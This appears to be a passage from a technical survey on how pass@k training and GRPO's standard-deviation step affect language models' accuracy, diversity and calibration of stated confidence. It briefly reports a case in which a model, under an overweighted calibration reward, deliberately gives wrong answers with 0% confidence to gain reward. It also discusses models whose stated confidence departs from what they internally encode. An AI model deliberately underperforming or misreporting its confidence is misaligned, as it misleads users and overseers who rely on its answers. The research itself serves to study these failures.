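Walder and Karkhanis trained two language models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, with different values of $k$ and tested them on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They also tried entropy regularization, which directly encourages varied output. The table gives success rates in percent.

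| Training | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@16 | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 22.2 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| $k=2$ | 21.5 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 58.7 |
| $k=4$ | 21.3 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 59.3 |
| $k=8$ | 20.7 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| Entropy regularization | 20.9 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

As $k$ rises, pass@16 rises steadily and pass@1 falls slightly. Entropy regularization lowers pass@1 about as much as training at $k = 8$ does, but raises pass@16 much less. This suggests that pass@k training produces variety that helps solve problems, rather than just making the output more random. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing $k$ during a run can improve both measures, so the drop in pass@1 may be avoidable.

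Supervised fine-tuning gives a similar result. Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the answers to MATH problems, without worked solutions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training with $k = 64$ raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. The standard errors are about 2.2 points for pass@64 and 1.6 for pass@1, so the rise in pass@64 is clearer than the drop in pass@1.

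In Ousherovitch and Tewari's reinforcement learning runs, ordinary GRPO reached a pass@32 of 35.8%, and a version trained for pass@16 reached 40.0%. A version trained for pass@4 beat ordinary GRPO even on single samples. They suggest that more varied attempts include a correct one more often, which gives the training more to reinforce. To test this, they fine-tuned one model for pass@16 and another in the ordinary way, then trained both with ordinary GRPO. The model fine-tuned for pass@16 solved about 5.6% of problems with a single sample, compared with about 4.1% for the other, but the test had only 100 problems.

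Single-sample accuracy can fall even though pass@k training pushes in the ordinary direction on every problem. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because problems share the same parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. Pass@k training gives the most weight to problems with low success rates. If improving on those makes the model worse at the others, average accuracy can fall.

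If a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, pass@k training with $k = 8$ gives the hard problem about seven million times the weight of the easy one. If an update then raises the hard problem's success rate to 6% and lowers the easy one's to 88%, average pass@1 falls from 47.5% to 47.0%, but average pass@8 rises from 66.8% to 69.5%. The decline on the easy problem barely affects pass@8 because a model that is right 88% of the time almost never fails eight times in a row.

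Barakat and colleagues looked for such conflicts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They compared 464 problems that it solved more than 85% of the time with 86 that it solved less than 10% of the time. Improving on the hard problems tended to lower average accuracy, and with the pass@k weights, this loss outweighed the gain from the easy ones. But they left out the problems in between and measured gradients only for the model's last hidden layer, so the result is better evidence that conflicts occur than of how common they are.

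They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 new problems. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The pass@1 and pass@8 gradients were slightly aligned at the start but conflicted by step 125, well before most of the fall in pass@1. These are changes from the model's starting point, so they don't show how ordinary training would have changed it.

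*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to the benefits of pass@k training on problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never solved. Optimizing pass@k did not make more of these problems solvable, and higher values of $k$ did consistently worse than ordinary training. The paper concludes that pass@k training mainly keeps a model from concentrating too heavily on solutions to problems it can already solve.

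This finding is consistent with the large weight on rare successes, because the weight has no effect when a group contains no correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 does. Walder and Karkhanis say that pass@k training restarts learning on difficult problem sets where ordinary training stalls, and the findings may disagree because the initial success rates differed. In either case, the claim about overconfidence depends on pass@k training reinforcing frequent successes less, which does not require the model to discover anything new.

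### Why a convex utility changes nothing for right-or-wrong rewards

Pass@k is a concave function of $p$, the chance that a sample is right. The argument that rewarding the best sample exaggerates reported probabilities depends instead on a sample's value being a convex function of its score, and this convexity has no effect if the score can only be 0 or 1.

For any increasing utility $u$, a sample that is right with chance $p$ has an expected utility of

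$$p\,u(1) + (1-p)\,u(0) = u(0) + p\,[u(1)-u(0)].$$

This is linear in $p$. Every sample scores either 0 or 1, so the shape of $u$ between those values doesn't matter. The best policy for a single sample is still to be right as often as possible.

Convexity matters when a model can swap a safe, middling score for a gamble, as the analyst paid by the Brier score could. A model answering a mathematics problem has no such score to give up.

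The pass@k weight comes from a sample's expected excess over its best rival, the same quantity that made the value of a graded score convex. With right-or-wrong rewards, a wrong answer never adds anything. A correct answer adds 1 only if all $k-1$ rivals are wrong, so it adds $(1-p)^{k-1}$ on average. This average shrinks as the rivals improve, which weakens the training pressure. With graded scores, the same calculation gives a curve that bends upward, which rewards exaggerated probabilities.

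Zhang and colleagues call both pass@k and max@k risk-seeking. They illustrate this with graded rewards, where one policy averages 6 whether it draws one sample or keeps the better of two, and another averages 5 with one sample but 7.5 with the better of two. With right-or-wrong rewards, however, pass@k is higher when the same average accuracy is spread evenly across problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@2 of 75%, while a model that always solves one and never solves the other has the same average accuracy but an average pass@2 of only 50%.

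Both effects can occur in the same training run if a developer rewards the best of several answers and includes stated confidence in the reward. The model's answers would then vary more from sample to sample, suggesting less certainty, while its stated probabilities moved closer to 0 or 1.

### Stated confidence after pass@k training

Pass@k ignores stated confidence, so any change in the model's stated probabilities would be a side effect. The experiments described above measure success rates and, in some cases, the variety of the output, but none reports ECE or any other measure of stated confidence. They support the claim that pass@k training keeps answers varied, but don't show whether it makes stated probabilities more accurate.

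Pass@k training could raise or lower overconfidence as a side effect. Suppose the Qwen model of Barakat and colleagues had stated an average confidence of 70.1% before training, in line with its accuracy, and kept stating the same numbers afterward. The fall in pass@1 would have left it overconfident by 2.4 points, even though pass@8 improved. If its more varied attempts had led it to state lower numbers, it could have become underconfident instead. To find out, someone would have to train copies of a model with $k = 1$ and $k = 8$ on the same problems, then ask both for their confidence on new ones.

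Such a test would also need to specify what the confidence refers to. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish response calibration, which compares confidence with whether one particular answer is right, from capability calibration, which compares it with the model's success rate on the question. They write this rate as $\mu$ and define it as the share of correct answers over unlimited samples. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and gets it right on this attempt, the ideal confidence is 100% under response calibration and 30% under capability calibration.

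For a confidence $s$ that depends only on the question, the two squared errors differ by a fixed amount. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over repeated samples

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-C)^2\big] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

The left side is the average error against individual responses, and $(s-\mu)^2$ is the error against the success rate. The last term measures how much correctness varies from one sample to the next, and no choice of $s$ can reduce it.

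Capability calibration in this sense is a stricter requirement than a low ECE. Suppose a model solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and reports its average, 60%, for every problem. Its ECE is zero, but its squared error against the success rate is 0.09 on every problem, because 60% is always 30 points off.

Existing pass@k results show how large the last term is. On a single problem, pass@2 minus pass@1 is $1-(1-\mu)^2-\mu$, which equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the average gap between the two measures is the average variance of correctness. In the Gemma results of Walder and Karkhanis, pass@2 is 25.4% after training with $k = 1$ and 26.8% after training with $k = 8$. Subtracting pass@1 from each gives an average variance that rises from 0.031 to 0.061. For the Llama model, it rises from 0.007 to 0.035. These figures are rough because each success rate has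 a reported margin of about half a point or more, but the increase is clear.

This makes calibration harder to compare after the two kinds of training. Even if the Gemma model stated its exact success rate on every problem, its Brier score, the average squared error against individual answers, would be about twice as high after training with $k = 8$. Someone judging by that score might conclude that pass@k training had damaged the model's calibration, when its answers had only become more variable.

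The success rate is more useful for predicting pass@k than the correctness of one sampled answer. If a model's confidence $s$ matches its success rate, $1-(1-s)^k$ gives its pass@k without drawing more samples. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-8B. Predictions based on whether one sampled answer was right had a squared error of 0.054 for pass@1 and 0.154 for pass@64. They also trained a probe, a simple model that estimates the success rate from the language model's internal activations, and its error was 0.047 for pass@1 and 0.013 for pass@64. When the one sampled answer is wrong, the first method predicts failure for every $k$, even if the model would probably succeed on a later attempt.

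When answers are right 30% of the time, best-of-eight training favors reporting 94% confidence in every answer. That number matches neither the correctness of an individual answer nor the 30% success rate. It is the chance that at least one of eight independent answers is right, so only someone who draws eight and can check them all could rely on it.

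## How GRPO's standard-deviation step drives forecasts to the extremes

A proper score can also stop rewarding honesty in training that never singles out the best sample. The best-documented case in language models comes from a routine step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's mean reward, the standard version divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

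The division keeps updates at a similar size whether the rewards in a group are close together or far apart.

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by their standard deviation changes how much each problem counts in training but not the goal. If a model solves a problem with chance $p$, the standard deviation of its rewards is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that dividing by it amounts to maximizing $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. This quantity rises whenever $p$ does, so the best policy for any single problem is still to get it right every time. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also describes GRPO's objective as a monotone rescaling of the chance of a correct answer. But an improvement at a success rate of 1% counts about five times as much as an equal improvement at 50%.

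Forecasts are different because the standard deviation of their scores, $\sigma$, depends on the event's outcome. If all the samples forecast the same event, dividing by $\sigma$ changes how much each outcome counts, which changes which probability is best to report.

### Why the likelier outcome counts for more

Suppose that all the reports in a group are near 0.8. If the event happens, they all score well, with small differences between them. If it does not, they all score badly, and the differences are larger. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences and shrinks the large ones, so the model learns less from its large mistakes.

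Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, express this as a formula. Let $\sigma_1$ be the typical standard deviation of the group's scores if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ the same quantity if it does not, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the corresponding mean scores. In a large group, the expected advantage of a report $q$ is approximately

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,\big[S(q,1)-\mu_1\big] + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,\big[S(q,0)-\mu_0\big].$$

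Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the outcome that produces the smaller spread of scores. Without this step, the two outcomes would have weights $p$ and $1-p$, and a proper scoring rule would favor the honest report.

In the earlier group of four reports, where the true chance is 70%, the standard deviation of the Brier rewards is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168, about three times as large, if it does not.

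| Report | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.70 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.80 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.90 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

With the division, 0.90 gains the most and the honest report slightly loses.

### A target that moves as the model follows it

The new weights have the same effect as replacing the true chance $p$ with a target whose odds are $\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$. Bereket and Leskovec studied numerically how the bias changes as the reports move. When the reports cluster closely, a short calculation, not in their paper, gives the target directly.

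Let the reports have a small standard deviation $\delta$ around $q$. Under a smooth proper rule, a slightly higher report changes the score at rate $(1-q)w(q)$ if the event happens and $-q\,w(q)$ if it does not. The two standard deviations are therefore about $(1-q)w(q)\delta$ and $q\,w(q)\delta$. Their ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is $q/(1-q)$, so

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{target}) = \operatorname{logit} p + \operatorname{logit} q.$$

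If the true chance is 0.8 and the reports have settled near 0.8, the target is 0.94. Once the reports reach 0.94, the target is 0.985, and after that 0.996. The target keeps moving because its log-odds always differ from the report's by $\operatorname{logit} p$. The reports rise whenever the true chance is above one half, even if they are already too high, and fall whenever it is below. The drift is slower when the true chance is close to one half. If it is 0.55, the reports have to reach 14 successive targets to pass 0.95, compared with two if it is 0.8.

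After the division, raising the report gains $1/\delta$ per unit if the event happens and loses $1/\delta$ if it does not, so the expected gain per unit is $(2p-1)/\delta$. Apart from the factor $1/\delta$, this is the rate for the absolute-difference score, which is improper because it rewards rounding every belief to 0 or 1. The division leads to this score whichever smooth proper rule the developer chose. A forecaster with exponential utility under the log score at $\lambda = 1$ in effect faces the same score.

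With two samples, the result doesn't depend on any assumption about clustering. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The higher report gets an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, which averages $2p-1$ when the true chance is $p$. If the true chance is 0.7, a report of 0.99 paired with an honest report of 0.70 gets an average advantage of +0.4, the same as a report of 0.71 would get.

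Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 reports for an event with a true chance of 0.7. When the reports were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ were about equal and the division did little harm. When the reports were concentrated around the true chance, the division favored higher reports, and it did so more strongly when the reports were already overconfident. With large groups, a training run can therefore improve at first and get worse only as the model becomes more consistent.

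Their simulations gave the same pattern for the log and Brier scores, and they conjectured that other strictly proper rules would behave similarly. The calculation above supports the conjecture for smooth rules, because the weight $w$ cancels whenever reports cluster closely.

### Experiments with yes-or-no forecasts

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reported an early sign of the problem. A 14-billion-parameter model was trained on prediction-market questions with the Brier reward and four samples per question. With division by the standard deviation and no safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model trained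 with the division reasoned that the chance was "almost zero" and reported 0.000.

These shares don't establish overconfidence by themselves, but Turtel and colleagues' explanation fits the formula. Confident forecasts usually earn a small gain and occasionally suffer a large loss, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps that difference in size out of the training signal. Removing the division didn't solve every problem, because the second model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish.

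Bereket and Leskovec tested the mechanism on 10,000 synthetic questions whose true probabilities they knew. They split the questions into 20 categories and gave each category a true rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their model, a minimal stand-in for a language model, chose one of 99 tokens representing probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, and learned a separate preference for each token in each category. The reward was the log score.

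With the standard-deviation division, the model learned to report 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75.1% in both cases, counting a report as correct if it was on the same side of one half as the outcome. This ECE is what complete collapse would produce, because a model that is always 99% confident and right 75.1% of the time has an ECE of 0.99 − 0.751 = 0.239.

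The collapse also destroys information. If categories with true rates of 55% and 95% both get a report of 0.99, no later adjustment of the reports can separate them. AUROC, the chance that an event that happened had a higher report than one that did not (counting ties as half), was 0.82 without dividing by the standard deviation and 0.75 with it.

GRPO also limits, or clips, how far a batch of samples can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec varied this limit and the number of updates per batch, but the ECE when dividing by the standard deviation stayed at 0.239, so clipping does not explain the result.

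The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and data from a CRISPR screen, in which biologists suppress one gene at a time and measure the effect on cells. The model received the names of the suppressed gene and 15 marker genes for a cell characteristic, then reported the probability of a strong effect, from 1% to 99%. The test used genes whose suppression was not in the training data.

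Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with two algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other samples from each sample's reward, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) subtracts a value predicted by a separately trained model.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
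| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice a difference. But a model with 67% accuracy that reported only 1% or 99% would have an ECE of 0.32, so the model trained with the division had mostly collapsed to those extremes. Each group had only four samples, so the effect does not require the large groups that the formula assumes.

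The gap may overstate the damage in ordinary use. The other three methods reached their best validation reward late in training. GRPO's validation reward started to fall much earlier, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late point to see where continued training leads. A developer who stopped training when GRPO's validation reward peaked would probably have had a better-calibrated model.

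### AlphaBet and forecasts with several outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. AlphaBet is a method for training a language model to search news archives and forecast an event on several dates before its outcome is known. Let $p_k$ be the chance of outcome $k$ given the evidence the model has found, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the scores across reports if that outcome occurs. In a large group, the division shifts the target to

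$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j p_j/\sigma_j}.$$

The target stays honest only if every $\sigma_k$ is the same. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant much larger than every $\sigma_k$ would restore the honest target, but it would also cancel most of the normalization.)

Ye and colleagues also show why no choice of score can prevent the problem in general. Suppose a developer doubles every score when the event happens and leaves the others alone. For an event with a 50% chance, the best report under the Brier score should rise to two thirds. But doubling the scores also doubles their standard deviation, so dividing by it gives the same advantages as before, and training can't reflect the new incentive.

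Ye and colleagues prove that, with several outcomes, the shift makes forecasts more extreme if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations. They warn that in other cases it can flatten forecasts or move probability between outcomes.

Dividing by the standard deviation can flatten a forecast when the model's reports vary most, in relative terms, on the most likely outcome, because that outcome then gets less weight. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the model is equally likely to report (50%, 25%, 25%) or (30%, 35%, 35%). Under the log score, the standard deviation is 0.255 if the first outcome occurs and 0.168 if either of the others does. The target becomes about 31%, 35% and 35%, so the most likely outcome is given the lowest probability.

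These results describe the incentive at one moment in training and assume that all the samples use the same evidence. In AlphaBet, each sample runs its own searches, so reports within a group can also differ because they are based on different articles. Experiments are therefore needed to determine the direction and size of the effect in practice.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the standard-deviation division under both a Brier and a log reward, changing nothing else within each pair. They tested the models on 797 combinations of question and date from Forecast-Dojo, a forecasting benchmark, with four forecasts for each. The table gives the results after 39 training steps. Its squared error is a sum over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

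| Reward | Division | Squared error | Log score | Invalid forecasts, of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's squared error on this benchmark was 0.731, so training with the division appears to have made the forecasts worse.

The Brier pair exaggerates the effect on probabilities, because an invalid forecast counts as a squared error of 2 and the model trained with the division produced many more of them. Leaving out invalid forecasts reduces the gap in squared error from 0.090 to about 0.04. The log pair gives a cleaner comparison, because its two models produced almost the same number of invalid forecasts and the gap stays at about 0.09 without them.

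The log reward was not exactly proper, because Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep the penalty finite. A forecaster who thinks an outcome is less likely than that gains by reporting zero and moving that probability to another outcome. But both models in the log pair had this incentive, so it does not explain the gap between them.

Ye and colleagues also compared each pair of models on only the forecasts that were valid for both, to keep invalid output from affecting the results. The models trained with the division were more confident, and their forecasts had lower entropy, meaning that they concentrated probability on fewer outcomes. Most of the increase in squared error came from a mismatch between reported probabilities and observed frequencies, and little came from a weaker ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Differences in accuracy were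 not statistically significant. In these runs the division sharpened forecasts, although in theory it can also flatten them.

Other researchers now leave out the division when they train models to express uncertainty. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cites Bereket and Leskovec and omits the division because it can magnify small differences in a Brier reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without it raised scores for faithful expression of uncertainty by 0.06 on average. A model trained with GRPO without the division can also become better calibrated. This version is often called Dr. GRPO, after a variant that also drops a correction for response length.

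### How this differs from rewarding the best sample

Max@k training and GRPO's division by the standard deviation both transform a sample's reward in a nonlinear way that depends on the rest of its group, but they distort reports in different directions.

In the group of four reports with a true chance of 70%, max@4 gives credit only to 0.60 and 0.90. The report of 0.60 improves the group's best score by 0.13 when the event does not happen, for an average credit of 0.039. The report of 0.90 improves it by 0.03 when the event happens, for an average credit of 0.021. Max@4 therefore reinforces 0.60, the lowest report, the most. GRPO's division by the standard deviation strongly discourages that report and reinforces 0.90, the highest.

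Under GRPO, each sample keeps its own advantage, positive or negative, however well the others do, so it gains nothing extra for covering an outcome they miss. Dividing by the standard deviation pushes all the reports toward the outcome the model considers more likely, whereas max@k scatters them on both sides of the model's belief.

Sampling the same question many times should therefore help distinguish the two distortions. After max@k training, the reports would vary widely, and averaging them would remove much of the exaggeration. Averaging would not help after training with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the reports would cluster around a single number near 0 or 1.

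Gao and colleagues show that if every sample receives the same group reward, such as pass@k, subtracting the mean leaves no training signal, so applying GRPO to the group's best score does not combine the two effects. Max@k estimators avoid this problem by crediting each sample only with what it adds to the group's best score.

Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ can also distort a model's confidence in its own answers, though less directly. When a large group contains both right and wrong answers to a problem, $\sigma$ is nearly the same whether a particular sample is right or wrong, so the division gives neither case extra weight and the honest confidence is still the best one to report. But when the answers are all right or all wrong, the rewards differ only because the stated confidences differ, and the division enlarges those differences just as it does when all the samples forecast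 the same event.

Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time and training uses groups of four. All four answers are right in 66% of groups and all are wrong in 0.01%, so nearly all the unanimous groups push the stated confidence up. The mixed groups do little to counter this once the confidences are close together, because most of the spread in their rewards comes from whether the answers are right or wrong. On a problem the model solves 10% of the time, the same process pushes confidence toward zero, whereas best-of-$k$ training never favors a confidence below the true chance of being right.

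## Whether best-sample training explains the calibration loss in language models

Max@k and GRPO's standard-deviation step can both distort a stated probability, but only if the reward depends on that probability. In most reinforcement learning of language models, a checker or reward model grades the answer, and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Models trained this way are still often overconfident.

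### How calibration changes after training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known early example of this calibration loss. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probability for an answer closely matched how often that answer was right, and post-training made the match clearly worse. The report measured the probability that the model would choose an answer letter, not a confidence level stated in its response. Post-training also combined several methods, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the loss.

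Later studies measured stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained it on HotpotQA, and also tested it on six sets of questions from other domains.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
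| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA and raised it on the other questions, but the model's stated confidence probably rose by a similar amount on both. If nearly all of a model's reported probabilities are too high, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum rises from about 93% to about 100% on HotpotQA, and by the same amount on the other questions. The ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy there rose by 23 points, probably much more than confidence did. It rose on the other questions because accuracy hardly changed.

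If a model reports 100% confidence in every answer, its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After right-or-wrong training, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.50, the same as for random numbers. But it was only 0.54 before training, so the reported confidences carried little information to begin with.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, right-or-wrong training raised accuracy from 59.0% to 70.5% and lowered a smoothed version of ECE from 0.330 to 0.223. Accuracy plus ECE was about 92% before training and 93% after. On two other competition problem sets, the sum was also between 91% and 93%, although accuracy ranged from 29% to 61%. The model apparently stated about the same average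 confidence however hard the problems were.

However, the model's confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a set of problems. On the 2024 problems, its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.88 under the right-or-wrong reward, so this reward doesn't always make confidence uninformative.

In both studies, most of the overconfidence was present before this round of reinforcement learning began, so the training objective can explain at most the change during that round.

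Comparisons of released models don't show a general loss from reinforcement learning either. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Across all six sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current minimum age, then gave the chance that the guess would be within a certain number of years. The true chances came from US life tables. On this set, the five models sold as reasoning models had a mean ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models.

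Reasoning models usually receive more reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, so if such training always damaged calibration, we would expect them to be worse calibrated than the other models, but they were better calibrated. However, the two groups also differ in size, developer and how much they reason before answering. The closest pair, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, had ECEs of 0.031 and 0.124, and even their training differed in several ways.

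Reasoning before answering seems to affect calibration by itself. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Wu and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.200 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on and 0.318 with it off. GPT-5 had 0.098 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.451. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and instruction-tuned models on short factual questions, and suggests that these questions need too little reasoning for the difference to appear.

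### Why a right-or-wrong reward leaves confidence uncorrected

A right-or-wrong reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, and it also encourages guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know".

Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing wrong answers to remove this incentive. For a threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would average $0.7 - 0.3\times 3 = -0.2$ by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would average +0.2, so it should answer.

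Wu and colleagues first told the model a random threshold with each question, but its refusals hardly responded to the threshold. They then had it state a confidence $q$, treated it as abstaining whenever $q$ was below the threshold, and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is

$$2qc - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2.$$

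Damani and colleagues used this reward, correctness minus the squared gap. The model trained with it had a smoothed ECE of 0.032 on the 2024 competition problems, compared with 0.223 under the right-or-wrong reward.

If the squared-gap term has too much weight, the model can earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. When a developer doubles the term, an answer with chance $p$ of being right earns $p - 2p(1-p)$ on average with honest confidence. This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, while an answer that is surely wrong earns zero if the model reports 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found this behavior in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one mathematics dataset, doubling the term cut accuracy on the easier problems from 51% to almost zero.

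Tan and colleagues also had models state their confidence during training, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so in theory no stated confidence was better than another. Models trained with this reward were still the most overconfident in nearly every comparison with models trained on rewards that scored confidence. The models had about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The experiments left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that step can't explain the result.

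If the model writes its confidence after its answer, the reward is already fixed when it chooses the number. If the answer is right, for example, training makes whichever number the model sampled more likely, whether 60% or 95%. These pushes cancel exactly on average, so the confidence tokens receive no systematic push. Stated confidence can still change because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to reason toward one definite answer may also learn to sound sure of it, but Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

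Models often contain better information about whether their answers are correct than their stated confidence conveys. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a linear probe to predict correctness from a reasoning model's internal activations at the end of its answer. Across two model families and four benchmarks, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to state confidence in line with the probe lowered its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones.

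*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right, even for reasoning models. These results are consistent with training that never compares the stated confidence with the outcome. But a model trained on the best of several scores might also keep accurate information internally and report something else.

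### Reward models that favor confident answers

Training on human preferences can reward confidence directly. This training usually scores responses with a reward model, a network trained to predict which response people would prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that such models tended to give higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of the responses' quality.

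A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reward includes the Brier score and a bonus of $b$ times the stated confidence. The best report for a belief of $p$ is then $p + b/2$, capped at 1. With $b = 0.2$, a belief of 70% becomes a report of 80%. If the reward contains no scoring rule, the best report is 100% for every belief, even if $b$ is tiny.

Selecting the best of several responses strengthens this bias. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes sampling several responses to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and fine-tuning on the one a reward model scored highest. Suppose eight responses are equally good, each states a confidence drawn uniformly at random between 60% and 100%, and the reward model scores the most confident one highest. The average confidence is 80% across all the responses and about 96% across the selected ones.

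This published recipe for a widely used model applies best-sample training to a graded reward, and it could well contribute to overconfidence. But the mechanism differs from the one that distorts a proper score. Under a proper score, an extreme forecast wins only when the outcome happens to favor it, whereas a reward model biased toward confidence gives the confident response a higher reward every time. Averaging the reward over all the samples would therefore also increase confidence.

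### Reinforcement learning on an averaged proper score

If reinforcement learning damaged calibration regardless of what it rewarded, training on a proper score would damage it too. The clearest test is from Turtel and colleagues, who trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions in runs that differed only in the scoring rule. Each run had 200 steps with 32 questions per step. They did not divide by the standard deviation or penalize movement away from the starting model.

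Training with the log score cut the expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043, and training with the Brier score cut it to 0.057. Two other proper scoring rules gave 0.045 and 0.054. When the log and Brier runs were repeated with three random seeds, the mean errors were 0.043 and 0.066. The three log runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, so it is uncertain which of the two rules is better, but every run had a much lower error than the untrained model.

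A fifth proper rule lowered the ECE only to 0.095. It puts most of its weight $w(q)$ near one half, and its weight at a report of 0.05 is about 110,000 times smaller than at 0.5. A forecaster who believes 6% but reports 2% loses almost nothing under this rule. The honest report is still optimal, but the training signal for such low reports is probably too weak to correct errors. Poor calibration after training on a proper score therefore doesn't show that the objective rewarded exaggeration.

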